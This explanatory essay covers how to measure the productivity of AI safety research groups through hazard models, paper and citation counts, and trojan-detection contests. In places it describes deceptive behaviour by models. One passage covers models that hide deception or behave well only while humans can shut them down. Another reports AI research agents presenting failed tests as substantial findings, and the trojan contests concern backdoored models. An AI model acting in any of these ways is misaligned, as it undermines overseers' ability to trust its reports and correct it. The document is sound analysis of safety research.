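# Measuring the productivity of AI safety research groups when their output is unobserved

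## What is the output of a safety research group, and why can it not be observed?

An AI safety research group is an organisation, or a team inside an AI company, whose main purpose is research to make AI systems less dangerous. Most of these groups worry mainly about catastrophes, such as humans permanently losing control of AI systems. Some work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Others study what goes on inside a model (interpretability) or test models for dangerous behaviour.

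Safety research groups belong to quite different kinds of institutions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research depend largely on donations. Universities have groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and a few governments run institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

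Donors would like to know which of these groups achieve the most so they can decide who gets the next grant, and researchers so they can decide where to apply. AI companies have to decide how much compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) their safety teams may use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend a fifth of the compute it had then secured on aligning superintelligent AI. Governments may face the question on a larger scale. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the US government require leading AI companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25 percent, to safety research with published results. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits, which someone would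 have to choose.

### Inputs, products and output

The inputs to research are researchers' time, compute, money, and access to models. Even these are poorly recorded in places. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, but Gan points out that this figure is based on best-effort labels for a single week. The company plans its compute as one pool and does not assess it workload by workload.

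Research then yields intermediate products, such as papers, software tools and trained people, many of which outsiders can see. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, for example, collects the titles of publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, uses a language model to classify each title as safety-related or not, and estimates how the safety share has changed over time. This estimate describes what the companies publish. It is a less reliable measure of how their researchers spend their time, because one company lists papers in an index while another puts selected posts on its front page.

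The output that matters to the donor is the reduction in risk that a group's research causes. Papers and tools may lead to this output, but they are not the output itself, since a paper that nobody acts on does not reduce risk. Ranking groups by papers or citations uses a proxy, something observable that stands in for the output.

Even if the output could be observed, "which group is best?" would have more than one answer. The example below compares two invented groups and, for now, measures risk reduction in arbitrary units.

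| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $20 million | $2 million |
| Total output | 40 units | 10 units |
| Average output per $1 million | 2 units | 5 units |
| Output of the next $1 million | 3 units | 1 unit |

Group A has the larger total output, but Group B has the higher average cost-effectiveness, which is total output divided by total spending. B's two senior researchers already supervise as many people as they can, so more money would do little there. Group A has already paid for its managers and computing cluster, so new money would go straight into experiments that are waiting to run. A therefore has the higher marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the additional output from the next dollar. A donor with a million dollars should choose A. Someone deciding which group to rescue from closure would need to compare their total outputs and budgets instead.

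Productivity means output for given inputs. It is similar to average cost-effectiveness, but money is only one of the inputs. A company team that can experiment on unreleased models may get more done per dollar than a nonprofit that cannot, though the nonprofit might do better with the same access. Economists separate productivity from cost-effectiveness with a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs and includes productivity as a multiplier.

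### A unit for risk reduction

The "units" in the table need to be replaced with something definite, and two papers that Gan released in November 2026 contain a usable definition. Both start from the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI), given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), which is about 11 percent for H = 0.12.

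Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the hazard at any moment as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the newest model. The term h(F) is the monthly danger of having a model that capable in operation, and k(F) is the danger of each further step up in capability. "Speed" converts k(F) into danger per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, measured in units of log-hazard reduction. Because the hazard is proportional to e^(−S), adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard, whatever it was before, and adding 0.1 cuts it by about 9.5 percent.

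Gan's S is the knowledge protecting a whole frontier lab, and the papers do not measure the output of individual groups. We can extend S to a single group by defining the group's output as the amount by which S would be lower if the group had never existed.

Suppose a group adds 0.1 to S throughout the dangerous period, and the risk without the group would be 75 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. The group's work multiplies this hazard by e^(−0.1), giving 1.254, and the probability falls to 71.5 percent, a reduction of about 3.5 percentage points. If the risk without the group were only 25 percent, the same work would lower the cumulative hazard from 0.288 to 0.260 and the probability to 22.9 percent, a reduction of about 2.1 points.

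The gap widens at the extremes. The group removes less than half a point if the background risk is 5 percent, and a little over half a point if it is 99 percent, because the remaining hazard still makes catastrophe nearly certain. People do disagree over this range. Gan cites a forecasting team that put AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Scores can therefore rank groups wrongly when different evaluators score them. A pessimist who starts from 75 percent would credit a group that adds 0.07 with 2.5 points, while an optimist who starts from 25 percent would credit a better group, which adds 0.1, with 2.1 points. The worse group scores higher in percentage points, although log-hazard units rank the two correctly.

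The timing of the knowledge also matters. In Gan's main scenario, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it dominates top experts at virtually every mental task. Three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three months. A group whose 0.1 arrives only then still removes about 2.6 of the possible 3.5 points, if people can use the findings immediately.

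The unit assumes that knowledge shrinks every source of hazard by the same proportion, but a real group might address only one kind of failure. Gan's numbers also cover only loss of control, so the output of a group that works on preventing terrorists from misusing AI would have to be measured against a separate hazard.

### How fast does safety research work?

Gan states that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. The models use a figure of 0.086 a month for the growth of S when a lab gives its usual 5 percent of compute to safety. At that rate the hazard halves about every eight months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, gives the same rate by the year, with twelve months of research adding about 1.03 to S and reducing the later hazard to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

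The number comes from a guess about risk. The AI Futures Project supposed, "for the sake of example", that AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of takeover, and that strict regulation based on outside risk assessments could reduce this to around 40 percent. Gan treats the regulation as if it were a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research carries on as usual. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk to 0.511. Waiting a year with the early model in operation adds 0.018, so the knowledge gained in that year has to reduce the original 1.386 to 0.493, which requires a rate of 0.086 a month.

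The answer depends heavily on the guess. If the forecasters had written 60 percent instead of 40, Gan's equation would give about 0.037 a month, and a halving would take about nineteen months. No observation of safety research is evidence against the slower figure. Gan acknowledges this, presenting the numbers as the consequences of someone else's judgments and adding in the paper on compute allocation that matching the target does not validate the model.

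An error of this size would matter in practice. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a maximum delay of one year. In the scenario, no rule can guarantee both unless the regulator can rule out a productivity below 57 percent of the fitted value. Moving the guess from 40 to 60 percent lowers the fitted value below that threshold.

The models also depend on an assumption about the marginal effect of compute on knowledge. In the models, half of the learning at the usual share of safety compute needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns something from watching its deployed models. The rest has diminishing returns, so doubling safety compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If real groups resemble the models, their average output per dollar will overstate what the next dollar would add, but the shape of the curve is also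 an assumption.

### Why nobody can see the output

The definition compares S with the group and S without it, but we can observe only one of them. Suppose the dangerous period ends without a catastrophe. On the 75 percent assumption, the chance of this was 25 percent without the group's 0.1 and 28.5 percent with it. Survival is thus 1.14 times as likely if the group did its work as if it did nothing, so it is very weak evidence that the group contributed. It would be about equally weak evidence for every other group in the field.

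In other fields, repetition solves this problem. Researchers can learn little about seat belts from one driver who survives, but much more from millions of drivers. To distinguish a 75 percent risk from a 71.5 percent risk with the error rates that medical trials commonly accept, an experimenter would need roughly 2,500 worlds with the group and 2,500 without it. There is only one world, and the event would happen in it at most once. The AI Futures Project makes the related point that after-the-fact evaluation is no use when a single failure is irreversible, so it wants risk assessments to look forward.

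Tests along the way can be a poor guide to the final result. The essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with car safety, where a test crash shows fairly well what a real crash would do, and gives four reasons why apparent success with AI can mislead. First, if a group changes how a model is trained and then catches it deceiving people less often, the model may have become more honest or just better at not getting caught. Second, a model may behave well while humans can still shut it down and differently once they cannot, and no test can safely reproduce a situation where they cannot. The other two reasons concern systems that do not exist yet. Experiments on weaker models may not carry over to human-like ones, much as results in mice may not carry over to people, and lessons from human-like models may not apply to systems far beyond human ability.

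Delay makes all of this worse, because a group may do its best work years before the models that the work protects are built. The essay was written when few models showed the behaviour that worried its author, and it calls this shortage of realistic test subjects temporary. That seems right, but once the dangerous systems exist, companies may copy and improve them so quickly that funders have little time to act on what they learn. A donor who waits for the evidence will miss most of the years in which the grant could have helped.

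Assigning credit is also difficult, even with better data. Suppose one group invents a way of detecting deception inside a model and another works out how to run it cheaply. Neither result does anything alone, but together they add 0.1 to S. Each group's counterfactual value, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is therefore 0.1, and the two values sum to twice what the pair achieved. If two groups instead make the same discovery independently, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual value of zero even though the discovery was worth a lot. Any ranking needs a rule for such cases, and the facts alone do not determine which rule to use. Counterfactual value is the right quantity for a donor considering a grant to one group, with the others taken as given, but it is clearly the wrong one for dividing up praise.

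A group's output also depends on whether other people use its results. A method for monitoring AI systems does not reduce hazard until a developer installs it. Suppose three companies each account for a third of the hazard, and a nonprofit's method would add 0.3 to the safety knowledge of any company that adopts it. If only one does, total hazard falls by about 9 percent, and the nonprofit's output is 0.09 instead of the 0.3 it would be if all three adopted the method, even though the research is the same. A team inside a company can presumably get its results used there more easily than at rival companies. Outsiders often cannot tell which methods a company has adopted or whether it would have developed them anyway.

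Finally, output can be negative. Methods that make a model do what people want also tend to make it more useful, and some safety research speeds up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. The AI Futures Project expects that most research is a mixture of safety and capability work. In modelling its proposal, it assumes that a 25 percent share of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent used directly for capabilities. In Gan's scenario, a lab normally accumulates 0.086 of safety knowledge a month. If a group's work brings every later level of capability forward by about five weeks, the lab reaches each level with about 0.1 less knowledge than it otherwise would have. A group that contributed 0.1 of its own would then have an output of about zero, even if its papers were impressive. Research can also do harm through false reassurance, since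 a technique that only teaches models to hide their bad behaviour could lead a company to release something it would otherwise have held back.

Gan treats the side effect on capabilities as a separate unknown and asks how much a regulator would gain from knowing about it. The regulator must fix the division of compute in advance, without knowing which of 13 versions of safety research is true. In the main case, the chosen rule can leave the risk of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the best informed choice would. Knowing whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that shortfall, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. The exercise covers only simple rules and a limited range of cases, so it does not show that productivity is unimportant. It does suggest that a measure that counts only a group's good effects could omit information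 a decision-maker badly needs.

### What a price would do

In most industries, economists can measure productivity without observing benefits directly, because the output has a price. Prices put a bakery's bread and cakes into a common unit, so they can be added up. They also reflect the judgment of customers, who have eaten the bread and would not keep paying for it if it were bad. Dividing a bakery's sales, corrected for inflation, by its spending on flour, ovens and wages gives a passable measure of its productivity. The measure is imperfect, since a bakery with no competitors can charge more for the same loaf, but it lets an economist compare thousands of bakeries without judging the bread directly. Prices also mean that a bakery whose ingredients are worth more than its bread loses money and eventually closes.

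Safety research has no market price that measures its value. Nearly everyone would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, including people not yet born, but the beneficiaries don't buy the research themselves. Donors fund it on their behalf and cannot observe how much it lowers the risk. A group's income therefore reflects its funders' confidence in it, which depends partly on its work and partly on how well it explains that work. Inside a company, the managers who set the safety team's budget also value the team because customers prefer a well-behaved model, so their spending reflects the value of a better product as well as the value of lower risk.

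Gan's models have the same gap. They track the services customers lose and the risk that remains, and Gan reports both without converting one into the other. Staff and chips have prices, but access to an unreleased model usually does not. So an economist cannot divide the value of a safety group's output by the cost of its inputs, as they could for the bakery. Financial losses also don't force a group to close when its research stops reducing risk, or begins to increase it, as long as its funders remain convinced.

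## What do counts of papers and citations show?

With no price to go by, a donor could start from what safety research groups publish. To turn a list of publications into a measure of productivity, someone has to decide which papers are about safety, who gets credit for each one, how to compare an old paper's citations with a new one's, and whether to divide the result by staff or budget. Any of these choices can change which group ranks first.

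### Deciding what counts as a safety paper

One way to decide which papers to count is by the motive for the research. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, collected papers partly to help donors assess organisations that work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. They excluded any paper that would probably have been written even without concern about transformative AI. This rule excluded most of the large literature on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), but it required them to guess why people had written their papers, which they admit is subjective.

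*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) selected papers by their content, counting technical work that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. It found 80 such papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about improving the human feedback that models learn from and 24 percent about interpretability. An earlier version of the study missed some relevant papers because of a fault in the code.

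Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used keywords in a larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They kept those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "alignment", "privacy", "bias" or "evaluation", which removed about half, and then had a language model check the rest. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies. The study covers more companies and more years than Delaney and colleagues did, but its definition of safety research is much wider. A donor who cares about losing control of AI presumably wouldn't want to credit a group for a paper on bias in hiring software.

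Researchers can also choose which papers to count partly by who wrote them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing collection of safety research with relevant papers from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors. This is convenient, but work by a researcher whose employer isn't on the list is less likely to be included.

Riedel and Deibel noticed that papers on the edge of their definition, such as those closer to self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate the citation counts. A small change in the definition could therefore greatly raise or lower a group's ranking.

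Whether output appears to rise or fall can depend on which documents are counted. Riedel and Deibel found 73 technical safety papers from 17 safety organisations in 2019 and only 50 in 2020. When they included papers from everyone else, the count fell from 92 to 82. When they included blog posts, it rose from 125 to 161. They couldn't explain the drop among the safety organisations, and it lowered their confidence in the data so much that they decided not to compare changes in output between organisations.

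### Splitting the credit

Most papers have several authors, often from different organisations. In an invented example, Group C supplies two of the ten authors on each of twelve papers, and Group D supplies three of the four authors on each of five. Each of C's papers involves three organisations, and each of D's involves two. The first author, who has usually done most of the work, comes from C on two of C's twelve papers and from D on four of D's five.

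| Counting rule | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every group on the paper | 12 | 5 |
| Credit in proportion to authors | 2.4 | 3.75 |
| Equal credit to each organisation | 4 | 2.5 |
| Full credit to the first author's group | 2 | 4 |

Whole counting, which gives full credit to everyone involved, puts C far ahead. Fractional counting by author gives C 12 × 2/10 = 2.4 papers and D 5 × 3/4 = 3.75, so the order reverses. Riedel and Deibel split credit equally among organisations, which would put C back in front, although they say the organisations' support was unlikely to be equal. Delaney and colleagues used the first author's affiliation, unless a company had published the paper on its own website, which would put D ahead again, but none of these rules takes into account who had the idea.

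Strauss and colleagues report their data both ways. Counting whole papers gives the universities 795 safety papers and the companies 383. Dividing the credit among authors reduces the totals to 438 and 255. The universities' lead shrinks from about 2.1:1 to about 1.7:1 because a larger share of the credit for their papers goes to co-authors elsewhere.

### Comparing citations

Citations are supposed to correct for the fact that some papers are more useful than others. But a paper from 2021 has had longer to collect them than one from 2025, and a paper about chatbots has more potential readers than one about decision theory. The usual remedy is to compare each paper with others of the same field and year. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, use this formula, where c is the number of citations:

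score = ln(1 + c) ÷ the average of ln(1 + c) for that field and year

The logarithm keeps a few famous papers from dominating the average, and a score of 1 means a paper is typical. Suppose a theory paper has 19 citations in a field where the average logarithm is 1.5, and a paper on language models has 99 citations in a field where the average is 4.6. The theory paper scores 3.0 ÷ 1.5 = 2, and the language model paper scores 4.6 ÷ 4.6 = 1. However, AI safety spans several fields. If a database classifies the theory paper under language models, its score drops from 2 to about 0.65, even though it still has 19 citations.

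Strauss and colleagues give citation totals for individual organisations. The figures below cover all the organisations' generative AI research, not just their safety research. Citations are credited by author and are not adjusted for field or the paper's age.

| Organisation | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
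| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

Carnegie Mellon published almost 14 times as many papers as OpenAI, yet OpenAI received slightly more citations. Among safety papers alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind also has more papers than all of them.

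A single paper can change these totals a lot. Strauss and colleagues note that their data omit the roughly 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total by 73 percent, past Stanford's. It's also debatable how many of those citations should count toward safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful to users.

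Strauss and colleagues also selected company and university papers differently. OpenAlex, the database that supplied most of the papers, contains nothing from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites and counted all of it as generative AI research. University papers had to contain a keyword such as "language model". They left out Meta's website, so Meta's total is probably too low.

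### Dividing by staff

Measuring productivity also requires dividing the count by an input, such as the number of staff. Suppose Group C has four full-time staff and Group D has ten. C then produces 0.6 author-weighted papers per person and D produces 0.375, so C is ahead again.

The number of staff at real groups is often a guess. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The technical estimate includes 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 10 at Redwood Research. The author used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

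People who worked at some of these groups disagreed with the numbers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed at 10, thought the right figure was about 18. If so, dividing its output by 10 would make the centre look 80 percent more productive than it is. He also thought the list missed many Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without calling themselves safety researchers. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25 non-technical staff, suggested that perhaps a quarter of the work there was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI.

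The company figures are harder to check. Another reader was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people. The author replied that one method had been to estimate staff numbers from the companies' research agendas and published work, and conceded that people who work on safety part of the time could add a lot to the count. This is a serious problem for calculating papers per head, because dividing papers by staff is partly circular if the staff estimate comes from the papers.

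A 2025 review of research agendas lists 21 papers under Anthropic, 14 under Google DeepMind and 12 under OpenAI, though it may list others under particular topics. Dividing these counts by the staff estimates gives 0.53 papers per person at Anthropic, 0.47 at Google DeepMind and 0.8 at OpenAI. OpenAI has the highest figure, but it would have the lowest if it had 30 safety researchers instead of the estimated 15.

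The review also counts papers by topic and gives a range for the number of people working on many of the topics:

| Topic | Papers | People | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into simpler parts) | 44 | 50–100 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Reverse engineering models | 33 | 100–200 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Control (getting safe work out of AI that may be hostile) | 22 | 5–50 | 0.4–4.4 |
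| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 | 0.2–1.7 |

Based on these numbers, researchers working on control could be half as productive as those working on sparse coding, or ten times as productive. Almost the only safe conclusion is that researchers who reverse-engineer models publish less per person than those who work on sparse coding, and that may be only because reverse engineering takes longer.

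Counting the names on papers avoids the need for staff lists. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) divides each company's citations in a year by the number of different people listed as its authors that year. The data are public, but the method ignores anyone who doesn't publish. If a team has 20 people and only five of them write papers, its citations per author will be four times its citations per employee. A team that adds its engineers to the author list will also look worse than one that leaves them off.

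Budgets would be better than headcounts for most donors because they include the cost of compute. But a company's total budget doesn't show what its safety team spends. The review of agendas, for example, gives the spending of Google DeepMind as a whole.

### Work that never enters the count

Companies have several reasons to keep safety research to themselves. Delaney and colleagues note that a method which makes models both safer and more capable could help competitors, and that details of a safeguard could help people get around it. Sometimes the researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper. In all these cases, the research could still reduce risk at the company that did it.

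Some nonprofits also publish little. By 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety groups, had stopped publishing its research by default. Apart from blog posts, its only 2020 entries in Riedel and Deibel's database were papers that had been available as preprints for several years before their formal publication. The database lists papers by date of formal publication, so an organisation can appear productive long after it did the work.

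A third group of researchers publishes, but in places that citation databases don't cover. Of Riedel and Deibel's 358 items of web content, 161 were posts on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Google Scholar does not collect citations for such posts. Riedel and Deibel sensibly left web content out of their comparison of organisations because their coverage of it was too haphazard, but the omission penalises groups that share their ideas mainly through forums.

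Gaps like these can distort comparisons between companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. It reports a clear fall in the share of safety work at Anthropic and a rise at OpenAI. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis had not covered. The author agreed that a second version should include it.

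A company's safety share also depends on how much of its other research it publishes. A second reader noted that AI companies publish little of their work on making frontier language models more capable, while DeepMind freely publishes research in other sciences. Suppose a company writes 20 safety papers and 80 others. If it keeps 40 of the others secret for commercial reasons, safety papers rise from 20 percent to 33 percent of its publications, even though its safety research is the same.

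### Do citations track quality?

The best evidence comes from outside AI safety. The UK periodically assesses its universities through the Research Excellence Framework, in which experts read researchers' work and rate it from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Funding bodies use the results to allocate about £2 billion a year, so the assessors have reason to take care. Comparing their ratings with citation counts shows how far the counts can replace expert reading.

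Citations are a limited guide to the quality of individual papers. Thelwall and colleagues compared field-adjusted citations with provisional ratings from the UK's 2021 Research Excellence Framework for 87,739 journal articles. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two gave the same ranking and 0 if they were unrelated, ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 across 34 fields. It was highest in chemistry and generally high in physics, biology and medicine. No field had a citation level above which every paper was excellent, and in each field at least one of the 25 most cited papers did not receive four stars, the top rating. In 11 of the fields, assessors who disagreed could look at citation data, so a little of the correlation may come from citations influencing the ratings.

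Citations agree with peer review much more closely for whole institutions than for individual papers. An official report on the UK's 2014 REF had found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4 between citations and the ratings of individual papers. For the same exercise, Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, compared the share of each university's papers that were among the 10 percent most cited in their field and year with the share that earned four stars. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in five fields, including physics, where it was 0.86. If assessors in physics had relied on citations instead of reading, half of the universities would have seen their four-star share change by less than about 3 percentage points, when the overall average four-star share was around 30 percent.

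Peer review isn't perfectly consistent either. Traag and Waltman estimated how much the ratings would change if different experts repeated the exercise. In physics, citations agreed with the ratings about as well as a second panel might. This result depends on an assumed level of disagreement between assessors, because their individual scores were not available. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) compares actual pairs of reviewers and similarly finds that, in the fields it covers, metrics generally agree with reviewers about as well as two reviewers agree with each other.

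Average citation counts would be less reliable for ranking safety groups than for ranking university departments, because the groups are much smaller. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, so its error shrinks with the square root of the number of papers. In the 2021 exercise, the average submission (roughly one university department) contained about 99 pieces of work, so the random error in its average would be about a tenth of the error for one paper. For a safety group with five papers, it would be nearly half the error for one paper. More than half of the technical organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* have five staff or fewer.

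Size can also make two measures appear to agree. In mathematics, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.96 between a university's total number of highly cited papers and its total number of four-star papers, but only 0.39 when they used shares instead of totals. The totals correlate more strongly because big departments have more papers of both kinds. For the same reason, a ranking of safety groups by total citations could look very plausible while showing little beyond which groups are large.

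Other errors don't cancel out, however many papers are counted. Riedel and Deibel warn that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and the most discussed topics are often not the most important. Fame probably also raises citation counts. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, the odds of being in the top 1 percent by citations were about 4.5 times as high for company papers as for university papers, even after allowing for topic. The companies' papers may be better, but people may also pay more attention to research from the maker of a chatbot they use. Citations can also miss a group's influence, because a developer can adopt an outside group's safety method without citing anyone.

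Citations track a paper's effect on risk even less closely than they track its quality. Suppose that a group's average citations correlate at 0.8 with expert ratings, as in the British fields with the strongest correlation, and that expert ratings correlate at 0.5, an invented figure, with how much the group reduces risk. If citations are related to risk reduction only through expert ratings, the correlation between the two is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Citations would then account for 16 percent of the variation in risk reduction between groups.

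### Why count at all?

Citation counts are cheap to compile, which is a stronger argument for using them than it may seem. The 2014 exercise cost an estimated £240 million to administer. In 2021 each assessor had around 370 pieces of work to score in about a year, which left little time for close reading. One analyst can compile citation counts for the whole of AI safety in a few weeks and repeat the job every year. Donors who can't afford to pay people to read the papers may have to choose between citations and reputation.

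Counts are also public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Riedel and Deibel released their data and asked readers to correct it. People could dispute the omission of the Anthropic blog and the size given for the Center for Human-Compatible AI because the figures were specific. A grantmaker's private impression is much harder to correct. In a small field, where the people who judge research often know the people who do it, a number that doesn't depend on friendships is appealing.

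The counts contain information. Thelwall and colleagues found a positive correlation in all 34 fields they studied, and Traag and Waltman concluded that citations might be an acceptable alternative to peer review in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

Citation counts are open to dispute, which weakens the case for using them. People rarely dispute the arithmetic, but they can reasonably dispute the definition of safety, the rule for sharing credit and the number of staff. Groups C and D changed places four times with no change in their work. Researchers would also have a reason to chase citations if grants depended on them. Counts seem most useful for raising questions. If a group has had ten staff for three years and has published almost nothing, a donor should ask why. There may be a good answer, such as a policy of secrecy or a method that a company already uses.

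### When AI agents write the papers

A paper has traditionally been some evidence of effort, because people had to spend months on it. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are making it weaker evidence.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how good such research is. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and some of its authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The other was about detecting when data have changed in a way that makes a model unreliable. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional computing power for experiments and full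 internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. But the original authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses but abandoned them after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as substantial findings. One reviewer called the leap from a few unsuccessful attempts to a general negative conclusion "highly non-scientific".

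The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. It is unclear whether the AI reviewers could replace human readers. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and because the experiment produced no good papers, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the system was recognising poor work or would have rejected any paper.

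The small experiment covered two questions in five runs, including pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The low price of these papers is a bigger problem for counts of papers than their low quality. Both agents used 40 percent or less of their credit, so each paper cost at most about $1,200 in model fees, plus the cost of the experiments. A group could produce a hundred for about $120,000 in model fees and post them all as preprints. Riedel and Deibel's minimum standard of quality admitted any paper that the main preprint server would accept, so under their rules a rejected paper on a safety topic could count as much as a good one.

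Counting only papers that pass peer review would help somewhat, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A group can therefore get more papers accepted by submitting more. If one bad paper in twenty is accepted, a hundred bad submissions will produce about five publications, and outsiders will not see the rejected papers.

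Better agents would solve the problem of quality but make headcount a worse denominator for measuring productivity. Suppose two researchers with a large computing budget supervise agents that write 40 sound papers in a year, while ten researchers without agents write ten. The first group has 20 papers per person and the second has one, but much of the difference comes from computing power, which headcount leaves out.

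## Can groups be compared on problems whose answers are known?

An evaluator could set several groups the same problem to find out whether their methods work, which counting their papers doesn't show. For example, the evaluator might hide a fault in a model and ask each group to find it, or pick a measurable bad behaviour and ask each group to reduce it. The evaluator can then see which groups succeed, although nobody can see how much their work reduces the risk of catastrophe.

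### Finding planted faults

IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began a large contest of this kind in 2020. Research teams, mostly from universities and contractors such as SRI International, competed to detect trojans. A trojan is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might train a security system to ignore any traffic that carries a secret mark.

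In the contest that *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes, the organisers built 19,264 models over several years and planted trojans in about half of them. They released some for practice and withheld the rest. Each team submitted a program, which the organisers ran on the withheld models without an internet connection. The teams' programs therefore ran on the same models and hardware, and no researcher could step in to solve a case by hand. The drawback is that the contest also rewarded good software engineering. Research code often needs its author nearby to keep it running, so a team with a better idea but fragile code could lose.

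Arguably the most successful approach was to work backwards from a model to the trigger for its hidden behaviour. Looking for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers was much faster but worked best on small models. Methods developed for images often failed on language, and adapting them took the teams significant work. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models, which are probably the models a safety donor cares about most.

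Even when testers plant the faults themselves, they don't know all the answers. Models sometimes pick up weaknesses that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these just like a trojan. A program that flags a model with only unplanted weaknesses is marked wrong, even though it may have found a real problem.

Some rounds were also very small. An April 2024 round on language models had only 12 test models. If half of them contained trojans, a program that guessed at random would get at least nine right about 7 percent of the time. If twenty teams guessed at random, the chance that at least one did that well would be 78 percent. A later round used 136 test models, which makes a lucky winner much less likely.

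The Rayan AI Contest had similar problems. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), written by the team that came second, reports the results for detecting trojans in image models. The winners were right 79 percent of the time, the runners-up 78 percent and the tenth team 65 percent. The gap between first and tenth may well be real, but the gap between first and second is probably too small to show which program was better. If the top two programs disagreed about a fifth of the models, the organisers would need roughly 7,700 models to tell them apart with the usual statistical confidence. Programs also had only one minute to examine each model. Since the best approach in IARPA's contest needed a lot of computation, a longer limit might have produced a different winner.

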